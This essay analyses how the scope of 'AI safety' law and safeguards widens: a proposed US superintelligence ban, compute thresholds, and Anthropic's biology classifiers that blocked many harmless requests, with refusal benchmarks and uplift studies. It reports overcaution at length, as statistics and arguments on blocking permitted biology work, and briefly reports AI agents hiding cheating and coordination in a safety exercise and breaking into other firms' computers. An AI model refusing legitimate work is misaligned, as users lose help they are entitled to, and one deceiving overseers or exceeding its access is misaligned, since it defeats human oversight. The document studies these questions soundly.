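Accounts differ on whether "AI safety" originally had a narrow or a broad meaning. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, wrote that for most of the previous decade the phrase belonged to a small group of people concerned about catastrophic risks, while researchers on bias and surveillance saw themselves as working in separate fields. But Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told him that academic researchers and technology companies' trust-and-safety teams had used a broad definition from the beginning, and that the British government had tried to narrow it when it set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023.

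So there are three candidates for the original meaning, and each implies that somebody else's concern was added later. Counting how people used the phrase over the years might settle the history, but none of the three accounts is based on such a count.

The case for a broad agenda does not depend on the history. Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar argued in *Science* in 2023 that companies and governments use unchecked digital technology to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights and democracy, so making AI safe has to include protecting those values. That year the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, asked the UK government for an "expansive" definition covering accidents, misuse, damage to social and economic structures, and poor working conditions in the AI supply chain, arguing that AI was already causing many kinds of harm. If funding and official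 attention depend on what counts as "safety", people who study those harms have good reason to want them included.

The opposing worry in 2024 was that a broad definition could make AI safety a partisan issue. That March, a committee of experts that advises the White House discussed what AI safety should include. Someone who attended told Albergotti that a broad definition grouped the apolitical task of preventing biological weapons with content moderation, which is inherently political. If conservatives came to think of AI safety as "woke AI", they could stop supporting work to prevent biological weapons. Google's Gemini model had recently produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black, and some advocates feared that such incidents hurt the whole safety movement.

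Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, wanted one name for stopping AI from killing everyone and another for making banks' AI systems lend fairly. Albergotti made a similar point about institutions, asking readers to imagine the US workplace safety regulator also having to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. Nelson replied that several items on the broad agenda, such as young people's mental health and fraud against the elderly, had some support in both parties. Her reply weakens the claim that breadth alone makes safety partisan, but it does less to defend grouping content moderation with weapons, because she did not list content moderation among those items.

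The British and American governments have since moved away from the word "safety". The British institute used to count biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy as relevant to safety. Singhal (2026) notes in *The Conscience Fallacy* that the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025 and refocused it on national security and crime. Its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the same year. The timing is consistent with the 2024 worry, but it does not prove that the broad meaning of "safety" caused either change. Both governments had other reasons to want institutes that sounded less cautious about a valuable industry.

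"Security" covers fewer subjects than "safety" had come to cover, though it may set weaker limits on them. Drawing on definitions from engineering and computing, Singhal describes safety as freedom from risk that society will not tolerate, so safety work can stop, at least for a while, once the remaining risk is tolerable. Security means enforcing a policy that someone has written, and this work has no natural stopping point when an adversary keeps adapting. Singhal argues that AI companies' safety frameworks are security by these definitions, because each developer sets its own limits and then checks whether its model stays within them. If he is right, how much the frameworks cover depends more on the companies' choices than on what the public would accept.

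### What the superintelligence ban would cover

Legislators can keep a law's scope from expanding by defining its terms, but a definition may be broad from the start. A clear recent example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in September 2026 and Congress has not passed. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), people generally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical AI that surpasses artificial general intelligence, which would equal human reasoning.

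The official summary of Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* sets a lower bar, defining superintelligence as a system with capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A system also qualifies if somebody could easily modify it to reach that level. The definition separately covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government.

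The word "match" brings in artificial general intelligence, which the usual meaning of superintelligence leaves out. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, was narrower, describing systems that "surpass human intelligence". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report from later that month, also said the definition required a system to exceed human ability. A model exactly as capable as a person would therefore be legal under these two descriptions, but under the wording that includes "match" it would be a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

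A 2025 Senate bill used a tighter definition for a much milder purpose, which was to have the government assess superintelligence. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises the definition as AI that can work alone for long periods in open-ended environments, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially modify itself to escape human control. "Most domains" is a stricter test than "a broad range", and a system has to meet the other conditions too. One might expect the bill with prison terms to have the tighter definition, since a mistake there does more harm than in a bill that orders a study.

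Whether today's models already match people "across a broad range" depends on the test. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, in March 2026. At launch, people could solve all of the puzzles, while leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

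AI does less well on tests built from paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3% of projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

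The summary does not specify whether the comparison is with an ordinary person or a skilled professional, so a prosecutor could cite the puzzles and a defence lawyer could cite Epoch AI. The freelance projects could help either side. Claude Fable 5.2 fell short on nearly three projects in five, but "a broad range" sets no minimum share, so equalling professionals on the rest might be enough. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects (Mazeika et al., *Remote Labor Index*, 2025), so a court that found today's models legal might reach a different answer about next year's.

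The bill's other prohibition may make this argument unnecessary. It also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The text lists six, and one is enough, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The traits that Reason and Roll Call describe include the capacity to:

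- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- get round restrictions to hack into computers;
- give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

Current models appear to have at least some of these. The libertarian magazine Reason points out that the sponsors themselves said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. It also cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. It is debatable whether doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill does not qualify "automate" in the same way. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent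 AI* (2026) describes deception by OpenAI's agents, which tried to hide their cheating and coordination during a safety exercise that summer.

The weapons trait fits oddly in the list, because helping a terrorist design a chemical weapon is dangerous but not obviously a step towards superintelligence. Including it puts a danger from misuse under a word about machines that outgrow human control, which resembles horizontal creep. Including the capacity to deceive people looks more like vertical creep, since a program can bluff at poker and do little else well. Haslam's term does not strictly apply to either, because the drafters widened the word in one step and in public. The bill would be broad from the day it passed, in the terms used for statutes such as Britain's 2001 anti-terrorism law.

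It applies to more than the companies that build models. Reason reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a listed trait, even for internal use. If an openly available model had such a trait, a student who kept a copy on a laptop would possess a prohibited system. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes the technology will lead to medical breakthroughs. Both he and Reason could be right, because a program that only finds tumours in scans would probably have none of the traits, while the general-purpose models that most people mean by "AI" might have several. According to the official summary, the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so developers might be able to keep some models after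 changing them. It is unclear, though, whether anyone can remove a language model's capacity to deceive.

### The case for defining it widely

The sponsors argue that companies are already losing control. In their announcement, they cited admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had broken into other companies' computers, and noted that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done. They also quoted the companies' promises to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and accused the companies of racing ahead regardless. Casar said that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk.

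A ban that takes effect only at superintelligence comes too late if a developer can lose control of a system before it is superintelligent, which is a reasonable argument for including precursors. Precursors can also be clearer criteria than the main definition, even though they cover more systems, because evaluators can test whether a model helps with weapons design or hacks into a computer, but they have no agreed test for whether it matches human cognition across a broad range.

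The argument supports acting early, but that doesn't require banning everything with a precursor trait. The sponsors compare their penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Nuclear law also applies well before anyone has a bomb, but it controls enriched uranium largely through licences, so power stations can still buy fuel. The precursor ban, as Reason describes it, is a flat prohibition. The bill's temporary pause is closer to the nuclear model, since developers could resume under new rules and release advanced systems once the department had approved them.

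Some people who share the sponsors' fears have objected on similar grounds. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary, but he opposes a permanent ban imposed by one country alone. He noted that Sanders's post announcing the bill mentioned only the pause, a part he considered defensible. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but asked for a more measured approach. Several current employees of AI companies, however, endorsed the bill. One of them, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

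A narrower bill would not necessarily solve the problem of definition. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. If the skinny bill used the larger bill's wording about automating or greatly accelerating research, it would drop the traits about weapons and deception but still cover the research tools that leading companies use now.

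### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

While Congress was considering a ban on superintelligence, the White House began using the word for AI in general. President Trump said in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. In an executive order on 29 September, he told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" but did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

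The order should have little effect on how a court reads the Sanders–Casar bill, which has its own definition. It could cause more trouble in texts without one. If a city council copied the federal term into a ban on buying "super intelligence" for its schools, a supplier of spelling software would have reason to worry, even if the council meant only the most powerful systems. A pollster who asks whether the government should prohibit superintelligence now has a similar problem, because some people will think of a machine that outwits humanity and others of the chatbot on their phone.

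Federal documents already use the name "super intelligence" for ordinary technology. The title of the Commerce Department's press release on its November chip rule refers to "American Super Intelligence Technology", but the rule covers advanced chips and rented computing power, whatever the buyers use them for. Someone who knows the word from the Sanders–Casar bill could take the title to mean that the United States has already built what the bill would ban. Koops would presumably not call the change "creep", since the president announced it and gave a reason, but it can still confuse people who missed the announcement.

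### How a fixed compute threshold widens

Legislators have used computing thresholds, which seem safer than verbal definitions, to decide which models their laws cover. California, New York and Illinois all use 10^26 operations, as does a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of that amount.

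The number stays the same but the price of reaching it falls. Suppose that a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million today and that the cost of computation halves every two and a half years. After *t* years the run costs

100 × 2^(−*t*/2.5) million dollars,

which is $50 million after two and a half years, $25 million after five and about $6 million after ten. If 10 companies can afford such a run today and 60 can afford one in five years, the law could cover six times as many developers without anyone amending it. At the same rate, after a little over eight years a run at the American threshold would cost what a run at the European one costs now.

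This wider reach can be justified. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no less dangerous because it was cheap to train, and cheaper training may let less careful developers build one. If legislators chose 10^26 because models of that size can cause catastrophes, the law should cover the 60 companies as well. But if they chose it to cover only the few most advanced models of 2026, whose abilities nobody yet understood, the same threshold will cover ordinary models in 2031. By then researchers may have studied models of that size for years, and defenders may have fixed the weaknesses those models could exploit. The original reason for the threshold would then no longer apply, and the developers it newly covered would mostly be smaller firms with less money for lawyers.

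Some laws limit the effect by adding a revenue test. The state laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers above a certain revenue, although smaller developers of frontier models still have some. The federal draft exempts any developer with revenue of $50 million or less. In the invented example, a start-up with revenue of $10 million that trained a model above the threshold in 2031 would have to report serious incidents in California but would have no duties under the federal draft's rules for frontier developers. The revenue test spares small firms paperwork, but revenue is no better than cost at indicating whether a model is dangerous.

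Lawmakers can also plan to revise the threshold. The federal draft would require annual recommendations, starting by January 2028, on whether to update its key definitions. California's law has a similar requirement, and New York's lets officials make rules. However, a recommendation does not change a threshold unless someone acts on it.

A dangerous model can also fall below the threshold. More efficient training methods let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. Suppose a model needs 2 × 10^26 operations to give useful help with a weapon in 2026, and better methods cut this to a quarter by 2029. The later model would need only 5 × 10^25 operations, so the American laws would not cover it, even though it would be just as dangerous. Distillation can also give a small model some of a large model's abilities with far less computation.

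Specialised models widen the gap. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations but used 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Its drafters evidently thought that a biology model trained with a thousandth of the computation could deserve the same attention. The state laws have no lower threshold for biology models.

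Falling costs are therefore a reason to raise the threshold, so that it doesn't cover too many harmless developers, while better methods are a reason to lower it, so that it doesn't miss a dangerous model. Both problems can exist in the same year, and no single threshold solves both. The *FRONTIER Act* lets officials only raise its thresholds, so they can correct the first problem but not the second.

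## Why safeguards block harmless requests

Unlike a compute threshold, which sorts whole models by a single number, a company's request filter has to sort millions of questions by what people might do with the answers, and two people can ask the same question for opposite reasons. Biology is the best-documented case, because in 2026 Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests in its most capable public model and later allowed some of them again.

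### Dual-use knowledge and the safety margin

Much of biology is dual-use. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Another is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

Anthropic sorts biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless, and clearly harmless. It intends to block the first two. Its classifier also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, so that it misses fewer dangerous ones. This extra blocking is the safety margin, and a harmless request that the classifier flags is a false positive.

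The size of the margin depends on how accurate the classifier is. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and its scores can be wrong by up to 10 points. The company wants to stop everything with a true danger of 60 or more, so it has to block every request that scores 50 or above. A student's question with a true danger of 45 might score 52 and get blocked. If engineers reduce the maximum error to 5 points, the company can raise the cut-off to 55. The student's question then scores 50 at most and gets through, and the company still stops everything it wanted to stop.

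Better engineering does nothing for dual-use requests, because a vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker may ask the same question in the same words.

### How Anthropic widened the block

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough. It was concerned that well-resourced malicious actors would seek the model's help with highly risky research, and models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, Anthropic's newest models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, without any training for the task. The company warned that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

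Fable 5 therefore passed most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and notified users when it did so. According to the system card, the technical report Anthropic published with the model, requests from developers' own software were instead refused by default unless the developers had arranged a fallback.

The system card also explains why the new block covered research as well as weapons. Anthropic distinguishes between two levels of danger. At the lower level, a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make an existing chemical or biological weapon. At the higher level, it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic treated the underlying model as having reached the lower level. It concluded that the model fell short of the higher level, but called this judgement much less clear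 than for earlier models, and it added the new classifiers to reduce that risk.

So the block covered more requests partly because Anthropic had broadened its stated reason for it. Questions about known weapons are a fairly small category, but the knowledge needed to invent a new weapon overlaps with ordinary research in virology and protein design. Anthropic announced the change and explained it, so this was an open extension rather than function creep. However, the larger danger does not explain why the model would refuse to tell a student what a prion is. That refusal was a false positive, one of many that Anthropic had knowingly accepted.

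### What scientists and other users objected to

Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. But according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Both figures can be right because most people use the model for other things. If 3% of sessions concern biology, a company can block every one of them and still report that 97% of sessions are unaffected.

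Silicon Canals complained that a model sold as state-of-the-art for scientific research could not explain what a prion is without passing the question to a weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepted that Anthropic was worried about biological misuse but called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad. Nathan Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* includes a comment from a researcher who works on genomic language models and would not try to use Fable.

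Blocking a harmless request could also disrupt more than one answer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that harmless requests had stopped some sessions mid-task. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*).

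These are individual complaints, and they don't establish how much research the block delayed. They do show that the frustration predated Fable 5 and extended to other models. In May 2026, the month before the launch, Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer at American Wetware, described his daily experience with leading AI models as "one of frustration," as quoted in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*.

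### The argument for releasing early

Anthropic did not dispute that the block was too broad. It had expected many false positives and argued that they were worth accepting, because the alternative was to hold back Fable 5 for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. That delay would have affected all users, including programmers, even though the problem was in virology.

This is a good argument against delay. Under either plan, a biologist would have had only Opus for biology that summer, so early release gave programmers something without taking much from biologists. It did harm people who had built Fable 5 into their work and then lost a session halfway through, or whose software received a refusal with no answer from Opus.

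But the argument justifies a broad block only for as long as it would take to build a better classifier. Anthropic needed about eight weeks to produce the first major revision.

### The August rewrite and later models

A classifier of this kind learns from a written set of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, prepared new training data and retrained the classifier. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could now answer questions about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology much more often, and could give doctors and nurses more help with clinical work.

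Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Requests in these fields went to the newer Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company checked that the new classifier still "generally" caught harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement doesn't include how many it missed before and after the change. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from more accurate classification and how much from accepting more risk.

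Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version on 1 September, described the same 85% more narrowly, as a drop in interventions on harmless questions about basic biology and medicine. Requests involving life sciences research and development still went to the Opus models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users, was more capable than its predecessor but remained below the higher danger level, so the company kept the same restrictions on research biology. In the system card, Anthropic held that judgement "with some uncertainty".

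The same announcement shows some of what outside scientists were missing. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins meant to attach to 12 biological targets, an early step in making many drugs, and almost half of its designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with the usual 10 to 15%. In August, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* had reported earlier results of this kind and acknowledged that the company's most capable model blocked life-science research tasks for users.

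Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) kept this division on 9 November. Fable 5.2, the public version, has strong biology safeguards, and biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos through a trusted access programme. The block on everyday questions shrank within two months, but the public model still restricted professional research five months after launch.

### Weighing wrong blocks against misses

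The classifier that makes fewer mistakes may not be the best choice for a company when dangerous requests are very rare and one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

In an example with invented figures, people send 1,000,000 biology requests, of which 50 are dangerous. Classifier A, which is broad, catches 99% of the dangerous requests but also flags 20% of the harmless ones. Classifier B catches 95% of the dangerous requests and flags only 3% of the harmless ones.

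| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests caught | 49.5 | 47.5 |
| Dangerous requests missed | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 199,990 | about 30,000 |
| Harmless requests blocked for each dangerous one caught | about 4,040 | about 630 |

The halves are averages over many batches of this size. Nearly all the requests that either classifier blocks are harmless. Even B, which correctly allows 97% of harmless requests, blocks about 630 of them for every dangerous one it catches, because harmless requests are so much more common.

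B makes about 170,000 fewer wrong blocks than A and misses 2 more dangerous requests. It is therefore the better choice only if a miss costs less than about 85,000 wrong blocks:

170,000 ÷ 2 = 85,000.

Most people would accept 85,000 small annoyances to prevent a pandemic, but most missed requests would not lead to one, because most people who get a dangerous answer will fail to do anything with it. Suppose a successful attack would be as bad as a billion wrong blocks. If one missed request in 10,000 led to an attack, a miss would be as bad as 100,000 wrong blocks on average, and A would be better. If one in 100,000 did, a miss would be as bad as only 10,000 wrong blocks, and B would be better. Nobody knows the real probability to within a factor of ten, so two reasonable people can look at the same error rates and choose different classifiers.

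The rarity of dangerous requests matters just as much. If only 5 of the million requests were dangerous, B would miss 0.2 more than A, and a miss would have to be as bad as about 850,000 wrong blocks to justify using A, the broader classifier. If 500 were dangerous, the figure would be about 8,500.

A fallback is milder than a refusal, which changes the calculation. Suppose a needless fallback is a tenth as bad as a needless refusal. Avoiding 170,000 needless fallbacks then does as much good as avoiding 17,000 needless refusals, so B is better only if a miss is less bad than 8,500 needless refusals. A company that uses fallbacks can therefore justify a broader classifier than a company that refuses.

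The fallback model may also give a dangerous user some help. If its answer does a fifth as much harm as the stronger model's would have, catching a request prevents only four-fifths of the harm. A's two extra catches then prevent as much harm as 1.6 misses would cause, and the break-even point rises from 8,500 refusals to about 10,600.

Treating a needless fallback as one-tenth as bad as a refusal may be about right for a patient asking about a blood test, because Opus can probably answer well. One-tenth is probably too low for a researcher, and a single average for all biology users hides this difference. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Opus 5 scored 29.0% on a test of scientific research tasks that Anthropic reported in September. The gap is only a rough guide, because the test covers more than biology and Opus 5 completed the biology tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. If a needless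 fallback is half as bad for a researcher as a refusal, the break-even point is 42,500 refusals before any adjustment for harm done by the fallback model.

### Routine research and hidden hazards

Testing real classifiers requires requests that experts have already sorted into harmless and dangerous. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, July 2026) provides such requests for testing AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. Fourteen experts wrote its 107 tasks. Sixty-one are routine analyses adapted from published research, such as designing small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. The other 46 are fictional "red-team" tasks whose hazard becomes clear only when someone analyses the accompanying data.

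The researchers tested 16 configurations, each pairing a model with the software that lets it open files and run programs. They gave every task to each configuration three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks, which had hidden hazards. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks.

Most refusals came from the companies' filters, which act before the model works on the task. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for instance, the filter stopped 40% of routine tasks and the model itself refused another 4%. The two refusal rates also rose together across configurations, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is the maximum. Wintermute and colleagues concluded that the filters were mostly reacting to words such as "pathogen" rather than to the underlying biology.

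The researchers then asked the agents to judge whether each task was safe instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the red-team tasks, compared with 13% before. The improvement was small, and it was measured on few cases because the filters blocked so many requests.

The headline result is easy to overstate because the experts deliberately chose routine tasks with alarming vocabulary and wrote red-team tasks without it, so a filter based on vocabulary was bound to do badly. The test shows that such filters miss well-hidden hazards and block some published science. It doesn't show how they handle openly dangerous requests, which they may catch very well. Not every refusal of a routine task is a mistake, since the researchers describe these tasks as potentially dual-use and not perfectly safe. They did not test Fable 5.

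Models can sometimes recognise a concealed purpose. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on three biosecurity-related tasks, one of which had a hidden malicious aim. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused that task every time. But the two Claude models also refused another task, which involved designing DNA fragments, in more than half of their attempts.

### Scoring refusals and answers together

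The biosecurity organisation SecureBio took a different approach and tested single questions. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe 542 prompts written by 15 experts with doctorates and divided into three sets:

- 249 on the narrow topics most relevant to a catastrophe, which a model should refuse for all ordinary users;
- 149 on dual-use research, which a model should refuse for the public but answer for verified scientists;
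- 144 on harmless biology, including harmless questions about risky subjects, which a model should always answer.

The researchers gave each prompt ten times to 52 models from ten developers. They scored each model on the share of the first 398 prompts it refused and the share of the 144 harmless prompts it answered.

Refusal scores ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The exceptions were mainly the strictest Claude models, and Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Its mistakes, like those of Claude Opus 4.7, were concentrated in harmless questions that bordered on risky ones. The Claude models were also more likely than other developers' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

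SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls the trade-off "real but bounded". Its best evidence is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 45.5% of the high-risk and dual-use prompts in the first run and 73.5% in July, after Google added a filter. The model's score on harmless prompts changed by at most about two percentage points. Over the same period, the refusal scores of GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 fell by 15 and 12 points, so any of these results may soon be out of date.

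On BioTIER, a model earns a point for refusing a dual-use research question, even if the person asking is a virologist with a good reason. This scoring follows from the policy SecureBio recommends, but it counts these refusals as correct and so cannot test whether they are. That limit matters more here than it does for SecureBio's own purpose. Beam's developers ran the same 542 prompts in November, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that a high refusal rate does not show what is lost when a model refuses legitimate biology requests.

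The scores also record only whether a model answered, not whether its answer was correct or useful. Marshall and colleagues did not test long conversations, languages other than English or deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards.

### Necessary trade-off or poor aim?

A better filter might block more dangerous requests without blocking more harmless ones, so companies may be able to do more than choose how strict to be. In BioSecBench-Refusal, the systems that blocked more dangerous requests also blocked more harmless ones, but those systems used filters that mostly react to the words in a request.

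Gemini's change suggests that a company can sometimes catch more dangerous questions while blocking almost no additional harmless ones. However, Gemini started from a low score and was still more than 20 points below the strictest Claude models afterwards. No model scored above 90% on both of BioTIER's measures. Later improvements may block many more harmless questions than early ones, as would happen if most dangerous questions were easy to recognise but a few closely resembled harmless ones.

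The harmless prompts may also be so easy that they fail to reveal some of the ways a filter hinders legitimate work. They are generally shorter and more conceptual than the other prompts, and only some of them resemble a scientist's detailed practical work. A new filter could obstruct a working virologist without lowering this score.

The Fable 5 case suggests that safeguards block everyday questions mainly because they are poorly targeted. Anthropic removed most of the fallbacks on these questions within weeks by writing more detailed rules and retraining the classifier, which would have been impossible if questions about symptoms were inseparable from weapons work. Anthropic also adopted a more precise filter once it had one, which is how we would expect a company to respond to the imagined offer of a free, perfect filter if technology had been the obstacle.

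Anthropic still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design because it regards them as dual-use, so interpreting their wording more precisely would not unblock them. When users are anonymous, the trade-off between blocking harmless requests and allowing harmful ones is nearly unavoidable, and the company can escape it only by learning more about who is asking. How broad the dual-use category should be is still debatable. Molecular design includes work on many medicines that have little to do with weapons, and Anthropic could probably restrict a narrower part of it.

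### How much the models add to the danger

All of this assumes that failing to block a dangerous request would do serious harm. *RefusalBench* (2026), a comparison of 19 models on matched biology prompts, calls it an open question whether strict filters keep models from meaningfully helping people cause harm or mainly impede legitimate research.

The largest public experiment on uplift found little of it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus, using a harmless virus.

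Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but even that was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial can't rule out a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps. The trial made the work easier in some respects, because participants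 did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Models have improved considerably since then. In *ABC-Bench*, every model tested scored higher than the median human participant on computer-based biology tasks. These scores are evidence of ability but not of uplift, because the 2025 trial showed a gap between test scores and laboratory success.

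Before the June launch, Anthropic ran a series of small exercises to test people working with Mythos 5. In one, six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI expert to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams outscored all of the specialist teams. The teams finished their plans in 16 hours, and the graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

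Anthropic called this its strongest single piece of evidence that the model was approaching the higher danger level. The evidence is suggestive, but there were only six teams. All of them had the model, so the time saved is the graders' estimate, not a comparison with people working unaided. In another exercise, five teams planned a biological catastrophe on paper. The non-experts reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, though every plan had at least one critical gap. Reviewers also found the model too optimistic and poor at recovering from its own mistakes. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the designs would have worked.

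By August, Anthropic said that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". This is consistent with the 2025 trial, which used older models and tested whether beginners could do hands-on lab work. Anthropic's exercises mostly measured how well people with training could plan. A model might be little help to a beginner who keeps contaminating cell cultures but a great help to a chemist or biologist who needs expertise from another field.

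If that is right, the evidence gives some support for the August block, which restricted research-level help, and almost none for the June block, which withheld an explanation of a blood test. An experiment like the 2025 trial, but with current models, would be a much firmer basis for either block.

The benefit of a block also depends on what people can get elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone can download, answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 high-risk and dual-use prompts. If its answers are as useful as Fable's, blocking Fable prevents very little. Anthropic's case depends on Fable's answers being much better. BioTIER can't show whether they are, because it doesn't grade answers.

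The most capable attackers may not need to get past a classifier. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model, although the company saw no sign that states were prioritizing this. The research block is therefore most useful against groups with enough training to benefit from the model but too few resources to steal it.

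## Mixed motives

Blocking biology questions annoys Anthropic's customers and brings the company no obvious gain, so it is hard to imagine a selfish motive for it. Two other safeguards on Fable 5 restrict people who may be building rival models, and critics suspected that Anthropic was using safety as a pretext for protecting its business.

### What counts as pretext

The imagined company that cited virus V but really feared lawsuits was giving a pretext. A company that restricts too much in good faith believes the reason it gives. A company with mixed motives also believes its stated reason, but it has another reason that it may or may not mention.

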